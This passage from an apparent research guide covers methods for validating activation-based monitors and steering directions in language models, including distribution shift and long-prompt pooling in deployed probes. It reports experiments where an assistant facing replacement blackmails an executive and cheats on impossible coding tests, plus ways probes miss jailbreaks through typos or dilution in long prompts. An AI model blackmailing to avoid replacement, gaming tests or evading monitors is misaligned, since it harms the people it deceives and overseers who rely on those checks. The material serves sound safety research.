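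Tian and colleagues tested whether a direction responds to passages like its own examples, while Turner's team tested whether it responds to everything its name covers. A direction that is active only on descriptions of brain-imaging studies could score near 100% on the first test and do badly on the second. The second test matters more for a "desperate" alarm, because users won't phrase their troubles like the top passages.

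Tian and colleagues also had to leave out many directions that were rarely active or that stopped responding to the example passages once shortened. In the largest autoencoder they studied closely, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled directions remained. Among the directions they could test, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 directions to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

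### Directions scored against human labels

Retrieval tests that judge only the top passages, including the one on 1,036 concept pairs by Scherbakov and colleagues, do not measure recall. Researchers can measure it with human-labelled sentences from every score level.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles. Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance matters. The researchers trained linear probes on four language models and also extracted concept directions with a Recursive Feature Machine, which fits a flexible predictor to the activations and finds the directions along which its predictions change most. The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC, each for the best of the four models.

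| | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences on the topic | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 0.951 / 0.985 | 0.922 / 0.976 | 0.863 / 0.913 |
| First concept direction | 0.936 / 0.984 | 0.868 / 0.943 | 0.846 / 0.877 |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 0.883 / 0.954 | 0.865 / 0.943 | 0.856 / 0.894 |

When both methods used the same training and test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the first concept direction in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. For governance, though, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs nearly matched the probe and had a higher AUROC than the concept direction. Vocabulary may therefore explain much of the governance result, as it may for the synthetic stories.

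These figures would be lower for a monitor that scores users' messages without asking the model about them. The researchers wrapped each sentence in a prompt that usually asked the model whether the sentence was about the topic. Without the prompt, the first concept direction's accuracy on governance fell to 76% in two models, from 85% in one and 84% in the other. Answering "no" every time would be right for 73% of the full set of governance sentences. The probe's accuracy stayed higher, at 83% in both models.

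The sentences also don't come in natural proportions, because a quarter of each set came from keyword searches for the topic. The environmental direction's AUROC of 0.984 is about the same as the one in the million-passage example, where flagging half the true cases gave a precision of 27%. The concept directions and probes were trained on sentences from the same collection, so the study can't show how well a direction built from synthetic stories would do.

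*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes a way to make a direction less dependent on one source. It builds eight emotion directions from 7,417 human-labelled comments in the GoEmotions dataset. To choose a layer, it tests the directions on held-out comments and on a separate set of emotional dialogues, then uses the lower of the two scores so that a layer that works on only one kind of text isn't chosen.

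### When the labels are disputed

All three experts agreed on 92% of the social labels, 90% of the environmental labels and 87% of the governance labels. Governance was also the hardest topic for every method in the table. Hazenoot and colleagues looked at one direction's most confident errors and found several where the label was debatable. For example, the experts had marked a sentence about directors' duty to disclose conflicts of interest as not being about governance. Only relabelling could settle whether the direction or the label was wrong.

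For a rare concept, a few careless labels can make the estimate of recall far too low. Suppose readers of the million passages recognise every desperate one but also mark 1% of the others as desperate. Below a score of 1, that adds about 8,400 false cases to 23 real ones. Across all the bands, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to about 11,000, and estimated recall above 3 falls from 50% to 5%. A second reader should therefore check every match in the low bands, since each one represents hundreds or thousands of passages. This removes careless mistakes, but both readers may make the same choice about an ambiguous passage.

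Dropping ambiguous passages makes a direction look better than it will in use. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses only comments with a single emotion label, which gives cleaner directions but leaves out the mixed feelings that a monitor will also be used on.

Keeping every reader's label and calculating the results under more than one rule is more informative. In the news comments that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people rated each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them said so. Requiring 83% or 95% agreement instead would leave fewer but clearer positives. A team testing the "desperate" direction could likewise report recall for passages that all its readers call desperate, and separately for passages that at least one reader does. If recall is 70% under the strict rule and 40% under the loose one, the direction detects clear desperation far more reliably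 than arguable desperation.

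## Testing whether the direction affects behaviour

A direction can have low error rates on natural text and still have no influence on what the model writes. This is acceptable if the direction is only used as an alarm, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute a bad reply to the "desperate" direction or prevent bad replies by changing it.

### Why reading and steering come apart

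Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the amount of desperation plus money talk, and the second is the amount of money talk alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only desperation, so the best detector is (1, −1). If desperate texts and other texts contain equal amounts of money talk on average, the two groups differ only in the first number, and the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises only desperation, while adding the detector also lowers money talk.

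Even a direction without this flaw may do little, because the later layers are sensitive to only a few directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with that concept. They approximate the effect of a small push v as

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a change in the activation into changes in the model's scores for every possible next token. The list r has a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

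The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.03 when q is 0.1%, as it might be for desperate words in a recipe, so the same push has roughly 16 times less effect there. The third, alignment, is how far the changes in output favour the concept's words.

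Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept. The output was sensitive to a median of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, and these directions changed with the context. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Because their measure counts words, it would not detect desperation that shows up in a decision.

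Some directions steer well but detect poorly, and others do the reverse. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave sparse autoencoder directions two scores. The input score is the share of a direction's top-activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens it most promotes. The output score measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become when the direction is boosted. A direction that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero, and boosting it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A "hair" direction had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81, and boosting it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

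High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Directions in late layers help choose the next word, so they can be active before that word appears. Paulo and colleagues describe a direction that makes a model write about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

### Controlled prompts

Before steering, a researcher can check whether the score follows meaning or wording by changing one and holding the other nearly constant. Sofroniew and colleagues used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the dose. In a second version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In the later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the dangerous dose, with a sharp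 peak just before the assistant's reply. The user sounds equally cheerful at both doses, so the stated mood alone can't explain the difference.

Their twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it are a looser test. They show that the "desperate" direction responds to an eviction notice that doesn't contain the word, but a direction for money trouble would respond to it too. A closer equivalent of the Tylenol test would be "My savings will cover the rent for another {X} months", with X running from 1 to 60.

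Larger numbers alone might raise a score. To check this, Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the Tylenol test on three open models, added ibuprofen and cough syrup, and included a harmless version in which the user has walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps. Scores on the directions they plotted rose with the drug doses and stayed nearly flat for the steps. Scores on a random direction also stayed nearly flat. However, they had picked the two directions per model, out of 1,036, whose scores rose most for drugs relative to steps, so the best of 1,036 random directions would have been a fairer comparison than a single one. The result shows that some concept directions track danger, but it is weak evidence about any direction chosen beforehand.

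A controlled prompt changes everything the model computes from the altered word, so isolating the direction's own effect takes steering.

### Steering in the two main studies

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether their emotion directions influence which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They had the model choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The activities' scores on the "blissful" direction correlated with their ratings at 0.71, and their scores on "hostile" at −0.74. The researchers then added each of 35 directions, one at a time, to the tokens describing half the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being preferred would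 have a 77% chance after the "blissful" shift and a 15% chance after the "hostile" one.

Across the 35 directions, the correlation between score and preference closely predicted the steering effect (r = 0.85). These are not 35 independent tests, because the emotion directions differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. If that shared component alone influenced preferences, steering with pleasant directions would raise the ratings, steering with unpleasant ones would lower them, and r would still be high.

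The blackmail experiment is more informative about "desperate" in particular. In it, an assistant learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting it, or adding "calm", lowered the rate to 0%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so neither an unpleasant emotion nor interference with the activations is enough on its own to increase it.

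Steering with the "desperate" direction also changed how often the model cheated on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the direction at 10% of the typical activation length, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. In one transcript where the steered model cheated, the text showed no visible sign of desperation.

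Testing only one strength can mislead. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added "angry" at 2.5% and declined at higher strengths. At 10%, the assistant angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with, so counting only blackmail attempts would make this look like an improvement.

Scherbakov and colleagues steered three models with 1,035 concept pairs, using 24 neutral prompts per pair. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (c), staying relevant to the prompt (i) and being fluent (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

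H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while a strongly desperate but incoherent answer scores 0. At the best layer and strength for each model, the mean score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for gemma-2-9b. These scores are not entirely due to steering, because an unsteered answer can also express the concept. The researchers therefore scored unsteered answers too, and the gain over those is a better measure of steering's effect.

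The highest steering strength, half the typical activation length, often damaged the text. An answer counted as repetitive if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. With steering towards the second concept in each pair, 47.0% of Qwen's answers were repetitive, compared with 19.1% of Llama's and 1.9% of Gemma's. With steering towards the first concept, the figures were 16.6%, 5.5% and 0.6%.

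Strengths are comparable between experiments only if the scale is the same. In a multilingual test on Qwen, the same researchers included the first token when computing the typical length, which made each push 10 to 16 times stronger at the same nominal setting. At the two higher settings, only one of 20 concepts, "uses first-person", got any credit for being expressed, and that was because the model repeated "I".

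### Random directions as a control

Adding a large enough vector in any direction disrupts a model, and the disruption can be mistaken for the intended effect. For example, a model that can no longer write coherently will also stop giving harmful answers. The control is to add random vectors of the same length instead, at the same layer and tokens, and measure how much of the effect they reproduce.

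Scherbakov and colleagues did this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They attached an optimised string of apparent gibberish to each of 520 harmful requests and found the five concept directions whose readings the string changed most. They then pushed the activation just before the reply back towards the safe end of each direction. An automatic scorer rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

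| Model | No steering | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen, random directions produced a third of the drop, and the rest is evidence that the concept directions affect behaviour. Reversing the push supports this, because random directions still lowered the score, to 0.400, whereas the concept directions raised it slightly, to 0.549. In Gemma, steering made almost no difference.

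The Llama result is weaker than the table suggests. A random direction has no preferred sign, so pushing in the opposite direction is an equally good control, and this lowered Llama's score to 0.263. The average over both signs is about 0.30, which leaves a much smaller gap to the concept directions' 0.201. Each model also had only three random directions, so the p-value for any one concept direction can't fall below 1/4.

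The researchers also steered the models on 100 ordinary requests. Safety refusals never exceeded 0.6%, so the concept directions weren't just making the models refuse everything.

Random directions may still be too easy to beat. Shafran and Geva found that difference-in-means directions have 90.4% more capacity than random ones of the same length, so they would change the output more even if they had nothing to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by comparing directions at an equal side effect instead of an equal length. They measure the side effect on neutral sentences as

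K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p_T)

where p₀ and p_T are the probabilities of each possible next token without and with steering. A weak direction gets a larger push until its K matches the others'. The researchers acknowledge that equal disruption on neutral text needn't mean equal disruption on the task itself. Directions built from shuffled labels, or from unrelated concepts, are useful further controls.

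### Averages and individual prompts

Suppose steering raises the probability of a desperate reply by 0.3 on 67 prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on another 33. The average probability rises by 0.135, although steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the prompts.

Steering with a vector can have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found this on almost half the inputs in many of its datasets. One suspected cause was that the vectors encoded whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal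 Analysis*, a forum post, describes a gun-rights vector whose average effect rose smoothly with steering strength while many individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

Steering can affect some kinds of prompt much more than others, and an average can hide the difference. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions that the models had answered wrongly. When repeated sampling had given varying wrong answers, steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. For confident mistakes, where the models had kept giving the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points.

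Alongside the average effect, a researcher should report the share of prompts for which steering shifted the behaviour the wrong way, and by how much. The training examples can give early warning that steering will be unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector.

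### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Naming a direction from its top passages describes what activates it. The name may not describe what the direction does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared names based on activating text with names based on the tokens a direction promotes. They tested each name in two ways:

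- **Input test:** a language model writes five sentences that fit the name and five that don't, and the direction should be more active on the first five.
- **Output test:** the researchers steer with the direction and with two random others, and a judge picks the set of texts that fits the name. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Names based on activating text did better on the input test, and names based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two sources generally gave the best results on both tests. One direction was active on text about business competition but promoted the concept of war. The two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

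The researchers also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 directions, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 directions and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output description was either broader than the input description or covered a different aspect of the same direction.

Output descriptions can also reveal directions that a corpus scan would miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took directions with no recorded activation on any text and wrote prompts based on the tokens those directions promote. The prompts activated 62% of the directions from the residual stream, which carries activations between layers, but only 9% of those from inside the layers.

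It helps to check a direction's effects before choosing it for steering. When Arad and colleagues discarded directions with low output scores, the average steering score in Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

### What each result permits

In the table below, a direction "reads" its concept if it beats the controls on natural text, and "steers" if it changes behaviour in the predicted way more than control directions with an equal side effect do. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, where the first tracks desperation but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but never varies in natural text. The direction v = (1, 1) can pass both tests, because its score tracks desperation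 through the first coordinate and steering with it works through the second.

| Result | Claim it permits | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and steers | The direction indicates desperation, and changing it can change desperate behaviour. It is a candidate for both monitoring and intervention. | That it caused any particular reply |
| Reads only | The direction indicates desperation and may work as an alarm. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a comparable case, in which a probe on tool-using agents had an AUROC of 99% but the model still failed to act. | That the model uses it, or that steering or activation capping (keeping the score within set limits) would help |
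| Steers only | Adding the direction can make the model act desperately. | That a high score means desperation is present |
| Neither | The tests don't support the label for this model, layer and set of prompts. | That the model has no representation of desperation elsewhere |

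## Checking whether deployment text differs from test text

Error rates measured on a labelled corpus hold only for text like that corpus. A deployed monitor may process other languages, longer conversations or text from another product's customers. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it can make a carefully chosen threshold useless.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of each jailbreak detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Depending on the model, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of those in the ToxicChat dataset and 15% to 26% of those in WildChat. Each threshold came from only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. The probe's training data also included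 Dolly prompts, which helps explain why Dolly prompts scored so low and the resulting threshold was too low for prompts from other sources.

When the researchers set the threshold on ToxicChat instead, the linear probe flagged about 3% to 5% of new harmless prompts from that dataset. But its average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The old threshold had caught many attacks partly because it flagged so many prompts of every kind.

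### Comparing the scores

The easiest check is to compare this week's scores with the reference scores at several quantiles, such as the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. If only the top percentiles have risen, a small group of conversations has probably changed, which can double the number of alarms without changing the median.

If every quantile has risen by the same amount, the cause may be a constant offset, for example from a change in formatting. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found such an offset in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* when they ran a truth probe built from plain text on statements inside a chat template. In the deeper layers of a Llama model, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones almost as well as a probe built for that format, so a new threshold would be enough. In the shallow layers, the ranking fell to chance,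 which no threshold can fix. They could distinguish these cases only because they knew which statements were true.

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, uses

D = the largest value of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)| over all scores s

where F(s) is the share of conversations that score s or less. With n old conversations and m new ones, chance alone produces a D above roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time.

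This test is weak at detecting changes in the upper tail, where alarm thresholds are set. Suppose a team compares 10,000 old conversations with 10,000 new ones, and the share above the alarm threshold has doubled from 1% to 2%. If nothing else has changed, D is about 0.01, well below the cut-off of 0.019, so the test does not detect the increase. Counting alarms would detect it, because the rise from 100 to 200 is nearly six times the standard error of the difference.

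With a million conversations on each side, the test can flag differences too small to matter. The cut-off drops to 0.0019, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation is enough to exceed it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on probe scores also raised an alarm in nearly half of the harmless cases when the model changed rather than the text. The size of the difference, especially near the threshold, is therefore more useful than whether the test raises an alarm.

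These calculations also assume that conversations are independent, which isn't true of repeated prompts from one user's script. Keeping one conversation per user, or resampling whole users to estimate the uncertainty, avoids this problem.

Comparing scores can also miss a serious loss of recall. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message and ran a probe that reads only the message's last token. At a false positive rate of 1%, the errors cut the probe's recall on malicious prompts from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many attacks. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. If 0.1% of real messages were malicious, this loss would lower the share of flagged messages from 1.10% to 1.08%, so a team watching the scores would see almost no change.

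### Telling old activations from new

Scores record only how far each activation lies along one direction. To look for changes elsewhere in activation space, a researcher can train a classifier to tell old activations from new ones:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new conversations and label each one "old" or "new".
2. Train a classifier on half of them, keeping all of a user's conversations on the same side of the split.
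3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the old and new text are alike, the accuracy should be close to 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives its variance as 1/(4n), where n is the number of test examples. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance.

An accuracy of 60% might still be normal, because any two weeks of conversations differ in their news, holidays and school assignments. A team can check by training the same classifier to separate two past weeks in which the monitor worked well. If that also gives 60%, the new week is no more unusual than the others.

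The method needs a lot of data, since half the conversations go to training. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared it with other shift detectors on two collections of small images they had altered in various ways. The table shows how often this method and one other detected the change. The other method runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each output of a classifier already trained to label the images.

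| New images available | Old-versus-new classifier | Tests on the existing classifier's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% |

When only a tenth of the images had changed, even the better method detected the change just 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. The percentages may be quite different for activations from conversations, but a new kind of user that accounts for 2% of the messages will be hard to detect with any test of the whole distribution.

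The classifier's main advantage is that it can supply examples. A researcher can rank the new conversations by the classifier's confidence that they are new, then read the top 50. These might all be in Portuguese, or all come from a tool that inserts error messages. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the top examples and checking how many the monitored system gets wrong. They found a harmless shift in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was statistically clear, but it didn't make the digit classifier less accurate.

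Neither kind of test can detect a change in what the text means. Suppose a survival game becomes popular, and players start asking the assistant for help, sending messages such as "we have food for one day and nobody is coming". Desperate people sent similar messages before, so the activations and scores may look the same as before, but the correct label is now usually "not desperate". *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) calls this concept shift and excludes it from its comparison of unlabelled methods because detecting it requires labels.

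### Breaking the results down

An overall rate can change because the mix of traffic changes, even if the direction works exactly as before on every kind of text. Suppose a "desperate" alarm has a false positive rate of 0.5% on ordinary chat and 5% on programming questions. If programming grows from 10% to 30% of the traffic, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.95% to 1.85%. To check for this, the team can calculate the new alarm rate for each kind of text and combine these rates in the old proportions. If the result matches the old overall alarm rate, the change in mix explains the rise.

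Language, length, topic and product are the obvious groups to start with. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows how a single score for unfamiliar topics can hide opposite failures that need different remedies. It tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. These detectors read text rather than activations. On code, DistilBERT, a small language model, missed far more attacks than usual but still raised few false alarms. A detector based on word frequencies kept its recall on code but raised more false alarms on legal text.

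The source of each text is also worth recording, even if nobody can say how that source differs from the others. David and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of 29 datasets. The probe reading the last token had an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out examples from the same mixture. When they left whole datasets out of training and tested on those, AUROC for five kinds of probe fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without added typing errors. The results varied widely depending on which dataset was left out.

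Figures for small groups are noisy. If the expected alarm rate is 1%, anything from zero to seven alarms in 300 Finnish conversations would be unremarkable. When the team tests many groups, at least one is likely to stand out by chance, so the team can use a stricter cut-off or check whether the same group stands out again the following week.

Breakdowns work only for properties that someone has recorded. A team that groups conversations by language and product won't notice that the direction fails on messages with typos unless it also measures spelling.

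### Labelling a sample

The share of conversations that a monitor flags depends on three quantities:

alarm rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose the "desperate" direction has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.1% of conversations contain desperation. Then

alarm rate = 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0108

or 1.08%. One month the alarm rate doubles to 2.16%. Better recall can't be the reason, because even perfect recall would raise the rate only to 1.10%. If just one of the other two quantities has changed, either prevalence has risen to about 1.5% or the false positive rate has risen to about 2.1%.

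| | Before | More desperate users | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Alarm rate | 1.08% | 2.16% | 2.16% |
| Precision | 7% | 54% | 4% |

The alarm rate is the same whether many more people need help or the monitor has got worse. Labelling 50 randomly chosen alarms would usually distinguish the two cases, since readers would find about 27 desperate conversations in the first and about two in the second.

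Prevalence and the false positive rate may also both have risen. If precision turns out to be 20%, for example, true alarms make up 0.2 × 2.16% = 0.43% of all conversations. With recall still at 80%, prevalence is then about 0.54% and the false positive rate about 1.7%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes conditions under which a team can detect a change in prevalence without new labels. The crucial one is that desperate conversations still resemble the old desperate ones, and other conversations still resemble the old others, so that only their proportions have changed. Recall and the false positive rate then stay fixed, and

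prevalence = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

which gives 1.5% here. But a team investigating a sudden rise in alarms has no reason to assume that condition. A new product whose ordinary conversations score slightly higher would break it, and the formula would report a wave of desperation that doesn't exist.

Labelling alarms gives little information about recall. In the case with 54% precision, prevalence is 1.5% if recall is still 80%, but 2.3% if recall has fallen to 50%. If the direction stopped detecting desperation entirely, the alarm rate would fall only from 1.08% to 1.00%. That is a drop from 108 alarms to 100 in 10,000 conversations, which is within the ordinary variation. Labelling 100 alarms would expose the problem, because readers would probably find no desperate conversations instead of about seven. To tell whether the direction had failed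 or the desperate users had left, the team would also have to label unflagged conversations from several score bands.

New labels can also improve a probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where serious harm was possible. Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes significantly. If a concept appears in only 0.1% of conversations, readers would need to go through about 16,000 random conversations to find 16 positive examples, or about 220 alarms if 7% of alarms are correct. Using alarms takes much less work, but they contain only the kinds of desperation that the direction already detects.

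Privacy rules may prevent a team from reading users' conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system, deployed in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that works from structured summaries instead of the original text. Such a system can detect that the mix of requests has changed. Unless the summaries record the concept in question, though, a team can't use them to check whether an alarm was correct, and would need users who have agreed to let people read their chats.

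### Long prompts and Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) reports how well probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks performed under several kinds of distribution shift. The probes took activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as input. The work informed the probes that Google then deployed in Gemini.

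The training set included ordinary traffic from one Google product. The validation and test sets used traffic from a different product, with non-coding requests for validation and coding requests for testing. The researchers removed personal information from all three sets. Because validation and test traffic came from the same product, the study doesn't show what would happen if a team kept its old threshold after moving to a new product.

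To choose a threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation sets:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare.

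The paper ranks the probes by a combined test error that is meant to use the same weights, but the published figures match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. The paper gives 6.2% for a linear probe that averages over all tokens and 8.6% for one that uses a rolling average. With a weight of 5, the figures would be 12.3% and 8.5%, so the rolling-average probe would have the lower error. The separate error rates are more informative than the combined error.

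| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Ordinary long traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest rolling average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

None of these probes was trained or validated on long prompts. Their results on short attacks are fairly similar, so a test limited to short text would not have shown that two of them were nearly useless on long prompts.

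The cause is how each probe pools its token scores. Suppose an attack is 50 tokens long and each token scores 4, while ordinary tokens score −1 and the threshold is 0. On its own, the attack has a mean score of 4. Inside a prompt with 900,000 ordinary tokens, the mean is

(50 × 4 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,050 = −0.9997

which is almost the same as for a prompt without an attack.

An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one and learns to give relevant tokens more weight. This isn't enough at such lengths. Even if each attack token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 attack tokens would supply only about 5% of the total weight.

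Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but accidental spikes become a much bigger problem at this length. Even if each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a spike, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

The rolling linear probe smooths the scores before taking the highest value. At each token j, it calculates

rⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5rⱼ₋₁

where sⱼ is the token's own score. The latest token supplies half the average, so a single spike of 10 among zeros still produces a value of 5. A plain average over ten tokens would reduce the spike to 1, while leaving a run of ten high scores at full strength. The selected probe uses windows of ten tokens in this way, with learned weights inside each window, and takes the highest window. Because of those weights, a spike can count for more than a tenth, but the probe still flagged far less ordinary long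 traffic than the rolling linear one did.

An attention probe trained directly on long prompts worked about equally well. It missed 1.3% of long-context attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long traffic, but training it cost 22 times as much.

The long prompts were partly artificial. The researchers made them by adding whole code repositories to real coding requests and attacks, until the average ordinary prompt exceeded 900,000 tokens. Such a prompt is a short request surrounded by a lot of code. A conversation that grows long over weeks of talking to the assistant is quite different, and the selected probe's 1.2% may not apply to it.

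In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, however, averaging was among the best methods and taking the highest token score did worse, probably because judging whether a situation is high-stakes often requires the whole conversation. A team should therefore test its pooling method on passages of every length it expects, and on both brief and sustained examples of the concept.

### When the assistant plays a character

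A shift can also come from persona instructions. Companies give their assistants names and personalities, and users ask them to play pirates, therapists or villains, but *Gemini* probes and most other detectors are trained on activations from a model in its default role.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests whether a direction built in the default role still fits when the model adopts another persona. The researchers built directions for traits such as assertiveness from the default assistant, then rebuilt them after prompting the model to adopt various personas. The direction for the same trait differed materially between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in probe performance and steering effects. A direction may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away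 from its usual character, which is when a safety team most wants to rely on it.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a related effect with a truth probe. They had models adopt the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. They then compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether, with falsehoods the character would have rejected. The probe consistently gave higher readings to the first kind. For personas created by simple fine-tuning, though, those readings barely moved towards the range for true statements, so the probe could still classify most of these falsehoods as false.

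Some directions keep working across personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a preference direction built from the default assistant to steer the model's choice between two tasks under six personas. On average, the model chose the favoured task about 5% of the time when steered strongly against it and about 95% when steered strongly towards it, and the effect was large for every persona. One caveat in the paper is that the direction might track compliance with the persona prompt instead of preference. The direction's effect on open-ended replies could also differ greatly between personas, since steering with it appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

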